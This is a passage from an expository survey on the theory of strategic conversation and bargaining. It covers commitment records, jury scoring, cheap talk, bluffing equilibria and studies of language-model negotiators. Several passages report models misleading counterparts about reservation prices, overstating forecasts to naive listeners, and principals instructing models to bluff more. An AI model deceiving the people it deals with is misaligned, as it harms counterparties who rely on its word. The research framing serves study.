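The implied concession comes at turn 2. The buyer's reply, "And then it got damp", continues the seller's story about the harvest, so by default the buyer accepts the part of the story that the reply continues. This default doesn't apply if the earlier content conflicts with what the buyer is saying. The reply doesn't build on the rival offer, so the buyer hasn't accepted that.

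Two older approaches would get this turn wrong. An earlier version of Lascarides and Asher's theory treated everything as agreed unless someone disputed it, so ignoring the rival offer would have counted as accepting it. A model by the computer scientist David Traum required an act of acceptance, and under its rules the buyer's reply would not have counted as one, so the two sides would not have agreed even about the harvest.

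At turn 5, the seller retracts the claim about a rival offer, along with the unstated premise that a buyer's offer shows what the rice is worth. Under Walton and Krabbe's rule, the buyer therefore can't reply that, by the seller's own reasoning, a $48 bid shows the sack is worth $48. The seller is still on record as valuing the sack at $60, but has no argument left for that figure.

"Done" accepts only the price. Lascarides and Asher observe that explicit agreement tends to cover only what it names. If someone says that John is a bad speaker because he's hard to understand, replying "I agree he's hard to understand" doesn't endorse the rest of the claim. So the buyer and seller agree on the new harvest and the $52, and close the deal while still disagreeing about the damp.

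Each row lists everything that currently stands, so the last row is enough to work out what the parties agree on. But it doesn't show that the seller invented a buyer, so anyone deciding whether to trust this seller again would also need the earlier rows.

Lascarides and Asher acknowledge that they also assume the two sides understand each other perfectly, but the two sides may interpret a deniable hint differently. If the seller had said "another buyer mentioned $60", the buyer might have recorded a rival offer while the seller recorded only a remark. A record can't settle that dispute, because the parties disagree about what should go into it.

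### Commitments that outsiders can check

The deal at turn 6 also creates duties to act. Singh's approach to software agents, which built on the C(r, u) notation described earlier, gives each commitment four parts. In the seller's commitment, the seller is the *debtor*, who owes something, and the buyer is the *creditor*. Payment of $52 is the *condition*, and delivery of the sack is the promised *result*. The buyer's duty to pay is a second commitment with the roles reversed.

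The seller's commitment becomes *active* when the two sides make the deal and *fulfilled* when the seller delivers the sack. It is *violated* if the buyer pays and the deadline passes without delivery. If the buyer never pays, the seller has violated nothing. The buyer can also release the seller from the commitment. In the haggle in the table, nobody named a delivery date, so a buyer who has paid and received nothing can't yet show a violation, because the seller can say that the sack is on its way.

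Singh developed this approach in opposition to standards that defined agents' messages by the sender's state of mind. Under one such standard from the 1990s, an agent should send an "inform" message only if it believes the content and wants the receiver to believe it too. Singh objected that nobody could tell whether an agent was following the standard, because the agents in a market come from different firms, which have no reason to reveal how their software works. Outsiders can, however, see the agents' messages, payments and deliveries.

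Singh's objection applies at least as strongly to language models. Whether they have beliefs is an open question, and the reasoning a model writes out before answering may not show what produced the answer. A rule that a negotiating agent must believe its own messages would therefore be very hard to enforce.

However, Singh's agents could exchange messages from a fixed list, and their designers could specify in advance which message creates which commitment. Language models write ordinary prose, so even if we track public commitments instead of beliefs, somebody still has to decide whether "I can probably do $52" is an offer.

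A public record also can't expose a bluff by itself. Detecting one requires knowing what the agent had been told, information that experimenters and principals often have but the buyer on the other side doesn't.

### Playing to a jury

A record of commitments doesn't show which side is doing better, so *Message Exchange Games in Strategic Contexts* (Asher, Paul and Venant, 2016) adds a third party, the *Jury*, which scores every turn. The Jury may be a real jury, an electorate or one of the speakers. In an online market, it could be whoever reads the log afterwards.

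A request for help illustrates why a one-round signalling game isn't enough. Someone who is moving house asks a colleague, "Are you available on Thursday afternoon?" The colleague replies, "I have a very important meeting on Thursday." The meeting is in the morning, and the person asking suspects this.

In the signalling game, a listener goes along with a misleading reply only if the speaker seems likely enough to be straightforward. But a listener may instead let the reply pass because a follow-up question, such as "So you are not available on Thursday afternoon?", might lead to an outright lie and some bad feeling. The choice depends on what would happen next, which a one-round game leaves out.

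A fixed number of rounds doesn't work either. A speaker who knows that a message is the last has no reason to be helpful in it, because nobody can respond. The other side can foresee this, so it has no reason to be helpful in the message before it. The same reasoning applies to every earlier message, so nobody bothers to ask anything.

Real speakers seldom know who will have the last word, so in a *Message Exchange Game* the players take turns adding to the conversation forever. Each player's goal is the set of endless conversations that count as a win for that player. A conversation that stops is treated as one in which both sides agree to stop and keep repeating that agreement. Bargaining experiments can break the assumption that there is no known last turn. Miceli-Barone and colleagues' rice trials stop after six rounds, so an agent that knows the limit knows which message is last.

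The Jury scores each turn by a formula:

score = (coherence + responsiveness) × consistency × credibility × chance of winning

- Coherence is 1 if the turn connects to the conversation so far, and −1 if it doesn't.
- Responsiveness is 1 if the turn addresses what the other side has just said, and −1 if it doesn't.
- Consistency is 1 until the Jury detects a contradiction, and 0 from then on.
- Credibility is the probability, in the Jury's eyes, that the player is of the "good" type.
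- The chance of winning is 1 if the player could still reach its goal, and 0 if it can't.

Suppose a seller starts with a credibility of 0.8. A turn that fits the conversation and answers the buyer scores (1 + 1) × 1 × 0.8 × 1 = 1.6. A turn that fits but ignores the buyer's last message scores 0, because the first two terms cancel. Each time the buyer successfully attacks a claim, the Jury multiplies the seller's credibility by a factor below one. If that factor is 0.5, the seller's best possible score drops to 0.8 after one successful attack and 0.4 after two. A player needs a long-run average above 0.5 to win, so after the second attack the seller can't win even with perfect answers unless its credibility recovers.

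After a contradiction, every later turn scores 0. It is unclear whether the seller's retraction at turn 5 counts as one. If the Jury compares everything the seller has said, "another buyer has offered $60" and "there isn't one" are contradictory, and the seller has lost. If it looks only at current commitments, as Lascarides and Asher do, the second statement replaces the first, and the seller loses only credibility. The second reading seems better for haggling, because under the first, a seller caught in a bluff would do better to stick to it than to retract it.

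Asher and colleagues add two requirements for winning. A player must have an answer to every attack and must not repeat the same move three or more times in a row. The senator's spokesman from the last section broke the second rule by repeating his line about reported gifts seven more times in two minutes. By then, viewers had good reason to think he was hiding something.

Dan Quayle broke the first rule in the 1988 vice-presidential debate. He said that he had as much experience in Congress as John Kennedy had when he ran for president. His opponent, Lloyd Bentsen, treated this as a claim to be Kennedy's equal and replied, "Senator, you're no Jack Kennedy." Quayle could only say that the remark was unfair. In principle he could have denied implying that he was Kennedy's equal, so a deniable implicature may still harm the speaker if they have no denial ready.

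Goals also differ in when a player can be sure of reaching them. A job candidate who only needs to mention a theorem succeeds as soon as she mentions it. A seller who must avoid admitting that there is no rival buyer can fail at any turn, and can't be sure of success until the conversation ends.

The theory fits haggling imperfectly because Asher and colleagues concentrate on contests that only one side can win, whereas a buyer and a seller both gain from a trade. Their definitions allow both players to win, but their Jury names at most one winner.

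### Scoring real testimony

The Jury's formula is also hard to apply to a transcript. Credibility is difficult to estimate, and telling whether a player can still win would require knowing every way the conversation might continue. *Strategic Dialogue Assessment*, by Zheng, Li and Beaver, replaces these quantities with labels that a reader can assign.

It also distinguishes between answers that the formula treats as equal. Ofshe, the defense's expert on police coercion, conceded under cross-examination that he had heard no officer shout at the defendant. He also said that the officers' questions specified what the answers should be. Both replies were coherent, responsive and consistent, but only the second helped the defense.

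Readers therefore label each reply as beneficial to the witness, detrimental, neutral, or no commitment at all. They also mark whether it was irrelevant, unclear, apparently dishonest or inconsistent with earlier testimony. Each reply then gets one score for benefit and another for penalty:

| Reply | Benefit | Penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Beneficial and clear | 1 | 0 |
| Beneficial but unclear | 1 | 0.4 |
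| Neutral and clear | 0.5 | 0 |
| No answer to the question | 0 | 0.5 |
| Detrimental but unclear | 0.4 | 1 |
| Detrimental and clear | 0 | 1 |

Irrelevance counts the same as lack of clarity, and apparent dishonesty counts half as much. A witness who words a damaging admission vaguely recovers part of the loss. A contradiction adds a penalty of 0.2 times all the benefit collected so far. If the rice seller had built up 2 points before turn 5, the plain admission that there was no other buyer would carry a penalty of 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.4 points. This is much milder than the Jury's permanent zero. A third measure tracks the balance over the conversation by putting the running totals of benefit and penalty on a common scale and subtracting one from the other.

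Zheng and colleagues concede that the weights are somewhat arbitrary. Their labels also don't account for deniability. The annotator instructions include "My company has a Swiss bank account," a near copy of Bronston's reply, and classify the implied "no" as a beneficial commitment. Under Asher and Lascarides's safety test, the witness could still deny having implied it.

The data are 3,325 question-and-answer pairs from cross-examinations in three American criminal trials: the West Memphis Three (1994), O.J. Simpson (1995) and Enron (2006). A journalist and two linguistics students labelled about 800 turns. All three first labelled the same cross-examination of around 150 turns, to measure their agreement, and then labelled separate parts.

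Zheng and colleagues tested the scores by using them to predict which side each annotator thought was winning at each turn. The predictions were right 74.6% of the time. This is weaker support than it looks, because the same person supplied both the labels and the judgment being predicted. The annotators often disagreed with one another about who was winning.

The researchers then gave the annotators' task to language models in 12 set-ups. They used six ordinary models, including GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, and paired each with a version or close relative that reasons in writing before it answers. In the table below, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no agreement beyond chance, or no correlation.

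| Judgment | Agreement among people | Models' average agreement with people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Type of commitment | 0.59 | 0.14 |
| Benefit | 0.65 | 0.23 |
| Penalty | 0.66 | 0.13 |
| Running balance | 0.83 | 0.27 |
| Relevance | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Clarity | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Honesty | 0.86 | 0.93 |

The models could usually tell whether a reply was relevant, clear and honest, but violations were rare, so high scores were easier to reach. They were poor at telling whom the reply helped. Larger models scored 0.16 better on benefit and 0.12 better on penalty. Written reasoning worsened penalty scores by 0.10 on average. Adding examples or general advice to the instructions changed little.

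The results also vary widely around these averages. On the running balance, Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning correlated with people's judgments at 0.62 for defense witnesses in the West Memphis case and at −0.71 for those in the Enron case. The Enron transcripts contain only 74 question-and-answer pairs, so a few mistakes could account for much of the difference.

Some of the errors are easy to follow. When Ofshe admitted that a court had once rejected a related line of testimony, one model first labeled the reply detrimental in its written reasoning. It then noted that he had limited the damage, switched between the two labels, and settled on beneficial. The model mistook an effort to soften a loss for a gain. A buyer's agent could make the same mistake with a seller who says, "One customer did send a sack back, but only because the bag was torn."

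Other cases are less clear. A lawyer asks a flight attendant whether she ever falsified an incident report, and she answers that, to her knowledge, a colleague once corrected one. Zheng and colleagues count this answer as helping her because it implies a denial. GPT-4o called it harmful to her, partly because a jury might infer that she was hiding something. That worry is reasonable, and the Jury in a Message Exchange Game would also penalize evasion.

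The courtroom test doesn't show how well a model would bargain, because Zheng and colleagues asked models to judge replies rather than write them, and deliberately chose a setting in which one side's gain is the other's loss. The models they tested are also well behind those of late 2026. Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues tested newer models, but their test doesn't require working out whose interests a reply serves. The courtroom data and code are public, so anyone can run the same test on a current model.

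## When should a listener believe or rely on what is said?

A buyer with a complete and accurate record of a seller's commitments still has to decide which of them to believe. Economists start by asking what the seller gains from being believed, and they usually assume that the seller has no scruples about lying. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, consider a speaker who tells the truth only when it is in the speaker's interest, and a listener who expects this.

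In their simplest example, a firm wants to hire a worker named Sally for either a demanding job that suits high ability or an easier one that suits low ability. Only Sally knows her ability. If she would be bored in the easier job when her ability is high and overwhelmed in the demanding one when it is low, the firm can just ask her, because lying would get her a job she dislikes. But if the demanding job pays so well that she wants it regardless, she will claim high ability whether or not she has it. The firm should then ignore her claim, even though this hurts her if the claim is true.

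Farrell and Rabin call a statement *self-signalling* if the speaker wants the listener to believe it when it is true and only then. A rice buyer's "I need small bags" normally meets this condition. "Another shop charges $1.20" doesn't, because every buyer wants the seller to believe it, whether or not it is true.

In theory, a listener might ignore even a self-signalling statement. If the firm treats everything Sally says as noise, she has no reason to choose her words carefully, and the firm is then right to treat them as noise. Every cheap-talk game has a *babbling equilibrium* of this kind. Farrell and Rabin find this outcome absurd when the speaker and listener have the same interests, because real listeners start from the usual meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe the statement.

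### Vague enough to believe

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much a speaker can convey when the two sides' interests partly agree. Suppose a wholesaler knows how much of a new rice a shop will sell next month. The shop knows only that the amount is between 0 and 1 tonne, with every amount equally likely. The shop wants to order what it will sell, and the wholesaler wants the shop to order b tonnes more. Each side's loss is the square of the gap between the actual order and the order it prefers.

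If b is 0.1 and the shop believes exact figures, a wholesaler expecting sales of 0.4 will say 0.5. If the shop learns to subtract 0.1, the wholesaler will add another 0.1, so exact figures can't remain believable.

Now suppose the wholesaler says only "slow" or "brisk", with "slow" meaning that sales will be below some cutoff t. The shop orders the middle of whichever range it hears, which is t/2 for "slow" and (1 + t)/2 for "brisk". A wholesaler whose forecast is exactly t must be indifferent between the two words, so its ideal order has to lie halfway between the two actual orders:

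t + b = ½ × [t/2 + (1 + t)/2], which gives t = 1/2 − 2b.

The cutoff is above zero only if b is below 1/4. With a stronger bias, the wholesaler would always say "brisk" and the shop would learn nothing. At b = 0.1, the cutoff is 0.3 and the orders are 0.15 and 0.65. A wholesaler who expects sales of 0.25 would like an order of 0.35, so it has a reason to exaggerate a little. But saying "brisk" would lead to an order that is 0.30 too large, while saying "slow" leads to one that is only 0.20 too small, so it truthfully says "slow".

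A third word wouldn't work. Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, give the general rule that each range must be 4b longer than the one below it. At b = 0.1, three ranges would have lengths x, x + 0.4 and x + 0.8. These add up to at least 1.2 tonnes, but only 1 tonne is available. Three words could work only if b were below 1/12.

Two vague words still help both sides. The shop's average loss falls from 0.083 to 0.031 and the wholesaler's from 0.093 to 0.041. If the wholesaler always gave the exact figure and the shop believed it, their losses would fall further, to 0 and 0.01. The wholesaler can't achieve this by talking, because once it has seen the forecast it will want to overstate the figure slightly. It would have to bind itself to honesty in advance.

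### Two hidden limits

When two sides haggle, both have private information and name prices. Chatterjee and Samuelson's *Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (1983) is about a single round of sealed offers, with the same midpoint rule as the rice trials of Miceli-Barone and colleagues.

Let both reservation prices be drawn independently from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely, and write v for a party's own reservation price. In one equilibrium, the offers are:

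- Buyer's bid: 2v/3 + 1/12
- Seller's ask: 2v/3 + 1/4

A buyer with a reservation price of 0.6 bids 0.483, and a seller with a reservation price of 0.4 asks 0.517. They don't trade, although any price between 0.4 and 0.6 would have suited both.

The buyer would gain nothing by bidding slightly more. A higher bid would win over a few more sellers, and each of those deals would be worth 0.6 − 0.483 = 0.117 to the buyer. But the buyer would also pay half of the increase to every seller who would have accepted the old bid. Asks start at 0.25, so these sellers' asks span a range of 0.233. Half of that is also 0.117, so the extra payments exactly cancel the gain.

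Under these formulas, the two sides trade only if the surplus is at least 1/4. Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere (2000), in *Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, report that this captures 84% of the possible gains, the most that any procedure could capture here. They also point out that in 7 cases out of 32, the offers reveal a surplus that is positive but too small, and both sides must walk away even though they now know that a deal could benefit both. Real hagglers would probably try again, and if they expected to, they would have made different first offers.

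The sealed-offer game also has infinitely many other equilibria. According to *Equilibria of the sealed-bid mechanism for bargaining with incomplete information* (1989), they range from this best case down to no gains. People seem to find a fairly good one. In the eight experiments of *The Sealed Bid Mechanism*, subjects captured a large part of the gains and behaved roughly as the straight-line formulas predict.

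The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no procedure can remove the problem. Suppose the two reservation prices are independent and a surplus is possible but not certain. Then no way of bargaining can meet all four of these conditions:

- Each side does best by acting on its true reservation price.
- Nobody expects to lose by taking part.
- No outsider pays a subsidy.
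- The two sides trade whenever the item is worth more to the buyer.

The proof by Ausubel and colleagues depends on how much money it takes to make honest offers worthwhile. A procedure can remove every reason to shade an offer by giving each side the whole surplus. The buyer at 0.6 would then pay 0.4, the seller at 0.4 would receive 0.6, and somebody else would have to supply the missing 0.2. This subsidy averages 1/6 per meeting. Entry fees can't cover it, because a buyer who values the item at 0 or a seller who values it at 1 expects to gain nothing and will refuse to pay any fee. Every other procedure that is honest and always finds the surplus gives the two sides the same average gains, apart from fixed fees, so it needs a subsidy too.

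The theorem covers conversations as well as offers, so talking longer wouldn't help parties who only follow their incentives. But it doesn't apply to the rice trials. The sellers' limits there are never above $2.10 and the buyers' limits are never below it, so both sides could always accept a fixed price of $2.10. Private information alone therefore can't explain why agents in those trials miss a deal.

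In a 1995 experiment by Valley and colleagues, people who could talk while bargaining captured more than the theoretical maximum. Farrell and Rabin, who cite the experiment, infer that some people tell the truth even when they have an incentive to lie.

### Sounding keen

Farrell and Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap talk can matter in bargaining*, showed why some buyers won't claim to be barely interested, even though the claim may get them a lower price. The seller may respond by giving up on the negotiation, and the buyers with the most to gain from a deal lose the most if that happens.

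For example, suppose a buyer who says "I'm keen" pays $2.00 for a bag of rice. A buyer who says "I'm just looking" has a 50% chance of being offered the bag at $1.60, and otherwise the seller turns to someone else. If the bag is worth $3.00 to the buyer, saying "I'm keen" gains $1.00, and saying "I'm just looking" gains 70 cents on average. If it is worth $2.10, the gains are 10 cents and 25 cents. Only buyers who value the bag at more than $2.40 will therefore say they are keen, so the seller can tell which side of $2.40 a buyer's value is on, even though buyers can say either thing for free.

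Backus, Blake and Tadelis, in *On the Empirical Content of Cheap-Talk Signaling*, studied millions of online negotiations and found that items listed at multiples of $100 received offers 8–12% lower but were 15–25% more likely to sell. They argue that some sellers use round numbers to show that they will accept a lower price to sell quickly.

This kind of talk works only when there is something to trade off against price. Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser (2026) proved in *Cheap Talk in Bilateral Trade* that if a seller with one good just posts a price after the conversation, talk can't raise either side's expected gain. Roughly, every buyer would send whichever message led to the lowest price. The theorem is consistent with Farrell and Gibbons's result because their buyer and seller both make offers after talking.

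Talk becomes useful again when the good comes in different versions and buyers disagree about which is better. In one example, a dealer has a single car, which cost $30 and is either red or blue. Half the buyers are "sticklers", who would pay $40 for their favorite color and nothing for the other. The rest are "enthusiasts", who would pay $48 for their favorite and $46 for the other. In each group, half the buyers prefer red and half prefer blue.

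If nobody talks, the dealer charges $46 and sells only to enthusiasts. On average, the dealer makes $8 and the buyer gains 50 cents. The buyer could instead name a favorite color before learning which car the dealer has. If the color matches, the dealer drops the price to $40 to win over sticklers too, and otherwise charges $46. The dealer's average profit rises to $9 and the buyer's average gain to $2.

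Buyers here have no reason to lie and no strong reason to be honest. An enthusiast who prefers red and says so gains $8 if the car is red and nothing if it is blue. An enthusiast who prefers red but claims to prefer blue gains $2 if the car is red and $6 if it is blue, which is the same total. A slight change in the numbers could therefore lead enthusiasts to lie.

### The invented rival offer

Inventing a rival offer is a more familiar bluff, and the buyer can test it by refusing to pay more. Suppose an item is worth $10 to the buyer and normally sells for $5. A seller asks for $7, claiming to have a rival offer. The buyer knows that 30% of sellers have a real rival offer, worth $6, but doesn't know which ones. The buyer can *yield* and pay $7, or *call* by sticking to $5. If the buyer calls, a seller with a real offer sells to the rival. A bluffer has to accept $5 and loses $1 in wasted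 time and damaged reputation.

| What happens | Seller's result | Buyer's gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No claim, sale at $5 | $5 | $5 |
| Claim, buyer yields | $7 | $3 |
| Real offer, buyer calls | $6 | $0 |
| Bluff, buyer calls | $4 | $5 |

Sellers with a real offer always mention it. If sellers without one never claimed to have one, the buyer would believe every claim, and those sellers would then want to bluff. If they always bluffed, 70% of claims would be false. Calling would then be worth 0.7 × $5 = $3.50 to the buyer, more than the $3 from yielding, so the buyer would always call and bluffing would lose money. In equilibrium, sellers without an offer bluff only some of the time, and the buyer calls only some of the time.

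The buyer's calling rate, c, has to leave sellers without an offer indifferent between bluffing and accepting $5:

7(1 − c) + 4c = 5, so c = 2/3.

The share of bluffs among the claims must also leave the buyer indifferent between calling and yielding. Calling gains the buyer $5 against a bluffer and nothing against a seller with a real offer, so it matches the $3 from yielding when 60% of claims are bluffs. Out of 100 sellers, 30 have real offers, so 45 of the other 70 must bluff. A seller without a real offer therefore bluffs with probability 45/70 = 9/14.

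In the courtroom game, the questioner had to guess how likely the witness was to be misleading him. Here, the incentives determine that probability. But the buyer still gains only $3.50 on average, the same as by ignoring all claims and never paying more than $5. The benefit goes to sellers with real offers, who average $6.33 instead of $6.

Raising the penalty for a caught bluff from $1 to $3 would not change how often sellers bluff. They would still do so 9/14 of the time, because that rate depends only on the buyer's gains. But the buyer would call 40% of the time instead of 67%, so sellers with real offers would more often get $7, and fewer deals would fall through.

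Without a penalty, a caught bluffer gets the same $5 as an honest seller, so a seller without an offer loses nothing by bluffing. If the buyer yielded even occasionally, every such seller would bluff, and the buyer would do better by never yielding. The only stable outcome is for the buyer to insist on $5 every time. Some sellers without an offer may keep quiet, which would make a claim to have one slightly informative, but at least 60% of claims would still be bluffs, so a claim wouldn't change the buyer's decision.

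### Tying one's own hands

Unlike a penalty for bluffing, which affects what a seller wants to say, a binding commitment affects what a party does afterwards. Schelling wrote in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that "to burn bridges behind one may suffice to undo an opponent." An army that burns the bridge behind it can't retreat, so an enemy who sees this must expect it to fight to the end.

A negotiator can commit itself by removing its option to back down, by giving the other side the last move (for example, by leaving a final offer and becoming unreachable), or by making it more expensive to give in. Suppose a rice seller has sold 50 bags at $1.60 and promised those customers to refund the difference if anyone pays less. Selling one more bag at $1.50 would earn 50 cents more than the open market pays, but would cost $5 in refunds. A new buyer who can check the refund promise has good reason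 to believe the seller who says "I can't go below $1.60."

Delegation can also bind a negotiator, as with the payment account capped at $1.20. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) points out that a firm using a language model can choose how patient its agent should act, regardless of what delay costs the firm. In 9,840 negotiations between models, the patience levels written into the agents' instructions accounted for 90% of the variation in the split that the experiment's design produced. However, both agents knew both levels. When the instructions are hidden, "my principal is in no hurry" is cheap talk again.

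Threats and promises both need some binding device when carrying them out would go against the speaker's interests. If a buyer who values a bag at $2.00 says, "Come down to $1.20 or I'll walk away," and the seller holds out at $1.50, walking away would cost the buyer 50 cents. If a buyer says, "Send the rice today and I'll pay $1.50 tomorrow," the buyer will be tempted to keep both the rice and the money. The speaker has to carry out a threat when it fails to persuade the listener, and a promise when it succeeds. The buyer could make the promise binding by depositing the $1.50 with a third party who releases it on delivery.

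Some statements about the future are credible on their own. Farrell and Rabin call a statement *self-committing* if the speaker would want to act on it once the listener believed it. "I'll be at the warehouse at nine" is usually self-committing, because neither side wants to wait there alone.

A statement can be self-committing without being self-signalling, and theorists disagree about whether a listener should believe it. In Farrell and Rabin's example, two hunters each get 9 if both hunt a stag and 7 if both hunt rabbits. If only one hunts rabbits, that hunter gets 8 and the other gets nothing. A hunter who says "I'll hunt stag" has reason to follow through if the other believes it. But a hunter who plans to catch rabbits would say it too, because persuading the other to hunt stag earns 8 instead of 7. The game theorist Robert Aumann concluded that the statement isn't credible. Farrell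 and Rabin take this argument seriously but suspect that talking would still help.

### Not caring about the last dollar

A negotiator can also gain by being known to have *coarse* preferences, which treat some different outcomes as equally good. In *The Benefits of Coarse Preferences*, Halpern, Heller and Winter (2023) describe a car buyer who considers $20,000 as bad as $22,000, and both worse than $16,000. A dealer who knows this gains nothing by cutting the price from $22,000 to $20,000, and so has more reason to offer something near $16,000.

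They also apply the idea to a prisoner's dilemma. Two players each get 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 11 and the other gets 0. Ordinary players both defect, because defecting gives each of them 1 more whatever the other does. But if both treat every payoff of 10 or above as equally good, neither has a reason to defect against a cooperative partner.

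A player can gain by secretly caring about the extra point only if the other player doesn't find out. If the other player sees the change and expects to be cheated, that player will defect too. Halpern and colleagues find that coarse preferences still work if each side is likely enough to see the other's, but make no difference if that chance is close to zero. They also find that the commitment works like a promise when both players have coarse preferences, because each tends to treat the other better, but can work more like a threat when only one player has them.

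### Dealing again

A seller who expects to meet the same buyer again has something to lose by lying. *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets* (2026) uses a sales game in which the seller knows whether each item is good or bad and the buyer doesn't. The seller earns the fixed price of 1 from every sale regardless of quality, but bad items are worth nothing to the buyer.

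Suppose a seller offers one item per round at a price of 1. Half of all items are good and worth 1.5 to the buyer, and the rest are worthless. A buyer who can't believe the seller shouldn't buy, since an item is worth only 0.75 on average. If the seller is honest and the buyer believes it, the seller makes a sale in half the rounds and earns an average of 0.5 per round. Lying about a bad item earns the seller 1 immediately, but if the buyer then never trusts the seller again, the seller loses an average of 0.5 in every later round. Honesty therefore pays if the seller expects at least two more rounds, which requires at least a two-in-three chance, after each round, that there will be another.

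The buyer must also find out about the lie and recognize the seller next time. If both know which round is last, honesty can break down in that round and then in each earlier one, just as helpful conversation does.

### When a language model does the talking

These theories assume that each speaker picks the message that serves it best, given how listeners respond. People rarely calculate this, but they may get close through experience. A language model's messages come from its training and its instructions, and often neither reflects the particular market. So a model selling in the rival-offer game won't necessarily bluff 9/14 of the time, or bluff less if real offers become rarer.

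Hasani Balyani and colleagues tested this assumption by giving eight models the wholesaler's problem in abstract form. The models generally gave the true number plus their own bias rather than a vague range, even when instructed to maximize their payoff. At a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of the numbers were within 0.002 of that sum.

Some of the models could produce the equilibrium answer when told how many ranges to use. Gemini 3.5 Flash then stated a correct range in 84–99% of its messages and GPT-5.5 in 65–80%, while the four models without built-in reasoning never did. The researchers point out that using ranges wouldn't have helped the speaker, because the listener was a statistical procedure fitted to each model's messages and learned to subtract the bias. With a bias of 0.1, the speaker's average loss is 0.01 when the listener subtracts the bias, compared with 0.041 when the speaker uses ranges.

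A listener who takes the number at face value would be worse off. If the true figure is 0.4 and the model reports 0.5, the listener acts on 0.5, as the model intended. This habit of overstating harms newcomers but not experienced listeners.

Words can also affect a model's actions in ways that have little to do with incentives. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026), four small models played ten-round games with or without a one-sentence message before each move. In one of the games, the same action is best whatever the other player does, so the players don't need to talk. Yet without messages, two copies of Qwen 2.5 7B both switched actions every round in 591 of 600 matches. Across all models and games, players switched 64% of the time without messages and 19% with them. These models are far weaker than the best ones of late 2026, so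 the exact rates probably don't apply to those models.

The agents' payoffs are also uncertain. Training for honesty may make a model reluctant to lie, in which case its messages aren't entirely cheap talk, meaning talk that has no direct effect on payoffs. But in Miceli-Barone and colleagues' study, agents often misled each other about their reservation prices, and the less informed side did better, contrary to theory.

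The listener's half of the theory is safer because it doesn't depend on how the speaker chooses its words. In the rival-offer game, a buyer should yield if more than 40% of claims are real, whether the seller is a calculating trader or a language model with odd habits. If a particular model bluffs only 20% of the time when it has no offer, about 68% of its claims are real and the buyer should pay the $7. But if the seller's principal learns that buyers reason this way, it can instruct the model to bluff more.

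Penalties and reputation are harder to carry over to language model agents. The bluffer in the example loses $1 because people remember being misled. A model that starts each conversation afresh has no record of getting caught, and its principal may be able to bring it back under another name. The loss then has to fall on the principal, and it will deter bluffing only if the principal changes the agent's instructions or replaces the model.

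## What do recorded negotiations between people show?

In the rival-offer game, sellers without an offer bluff 9/14 of the time, but that figure comes entirely from the payoffs in the example. To find out how often people bluff, researchers need to know what the negotiators said and what they privately knew at the time. Five public collections of recorded negotiations include at least some of this private information.

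| Collection | Task | Size | Private information on file |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| STAC | Trading resources in a board game | 59 games | Each player's hand at every message |
| Deal or No Deal | Dividing books, hats and balls | 5,808 dialogues | What each item is worth to each side |
| CraigslistBargain | Haggling over second-hand goods | 6,682 dialogues | The buyer's target price |
| CaSiNo | Dividing food, water and firewood | 1,030 dialogues | Each side's order of priorities |
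| Diplomacy | Making and breaking alliances in a war game | 17,289 messages | Which messages the senders meant as lies |

### Trading in Catan

Asher and Lascarides based their theory of strategic conversation on a handful of examples. They also helped build STAC, a collection of typed chat from an online version of the board game *The Settlers of Catan*. Players collect ore, wood, wheat, clay and sheep to build roads and towns, and the first to reach ten points wins. Players seldom have everything they need, so they trade, but they can't see what the others hold. The researchers changed the software so that players had to agree on a trade in the chat before making it.

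*Discourse Structure and Dialogue Acts in Multiparty Dialogue*, by Asher, Hunter and colleagues, describes a release with 36 fully annotated games containing 1,081 dialogues. Annotators labelled each clause as an offer, counteroffer, acceptance, refusal or something else, and noted which goods the speaker wanted or would give. They also marked how each clause connects to earlier ones, using the same types of connection as Asher and Lascarides's theory. Agreement between annotators, where 1 is perfect, was 0.72 on which clauses are connected and 0.58 on the type of connection. Experts then revised the annotations.

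These connections affect what a player has put on record. Perret, Afantenos and colleagues (2014), in *Revealing Resources in Strategic Contexts*, took seven of the games and marked what each message reveals about the speaker's hand. One exchange runs roughly as follows:

| What happens | What it reveals |
| --- | --- |
| Player 1 asks whether anyone has wood. | Nothing |
| Player 2 says no. | Player 2 has no wood. |
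| Player 1 offers Player 3 ore for a wood. | Player 1 has at least one ore. |
| Player 3 says yes, but needs to keep it. | Player 3 has at least one wood. |
| Player 3 asks for two ore instead. | Player 3 has at least one wood. |
| Player 1 apologizes for having just one. | Player 1 has exactly one ore. |

Player 2's "no" is about wood only because it answers Player 1's question. In a chat with several players, it isn't always obvious which question a reply answers. Asher and colleagues found that connecting every clause to the one just before it recovers only 57% of the true connections.

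About 21% of the messages revealed something about the speaker's hand. Perret and colleagues trained a program to spot these messages, and it classified 89% of all messages correctly, compared with 82% for a rule that looks only for the name of a resource. The program correctly named both the resource and the quantity for 57% of the messages it flagged.

### Ways to hide a hand

Players have good reason to keep their resources secret. Perret and colleagues cite simulations in which a computer player that could see its opponents' resources got more of its offers accepted and won more games. But in the logs, they found that people rarely lied about their resources, preferring to avoid a direct answer by making a counteroffer, being vague or changing the subject.

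Guhe and Lascarides (2012), in *Trading in a multiplayer board game*, give examples from 21 pilot games, played mostly by students in Edinburgh. The software recorded every hand, so they could tell whether players who didn't trade were unable or unwilling to. Some players refused honestly, like the one who wrote, "sorry, i'm holding on to mine." Others said nothing. One player used misdirection when asked, "anyone for ore or wheat?" The player had two of each but replied, "i have ore," which was true but implied having no wheat. A player with two clay and two wheat lied outright to turn down a swap of one for the other, writing, "sorry have none of that!"

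The lies Guhe and Lascarides found were mostly refusals. They explain that a false offer would bring little benefit and could harm the liar if discovered. Falsely claiming to have none of a resource is safer, since the other players can't see the liar's hand, and it sounds friendlier than "I have some but you can't have it." Players like to seem cooperative because they may need a trade later.

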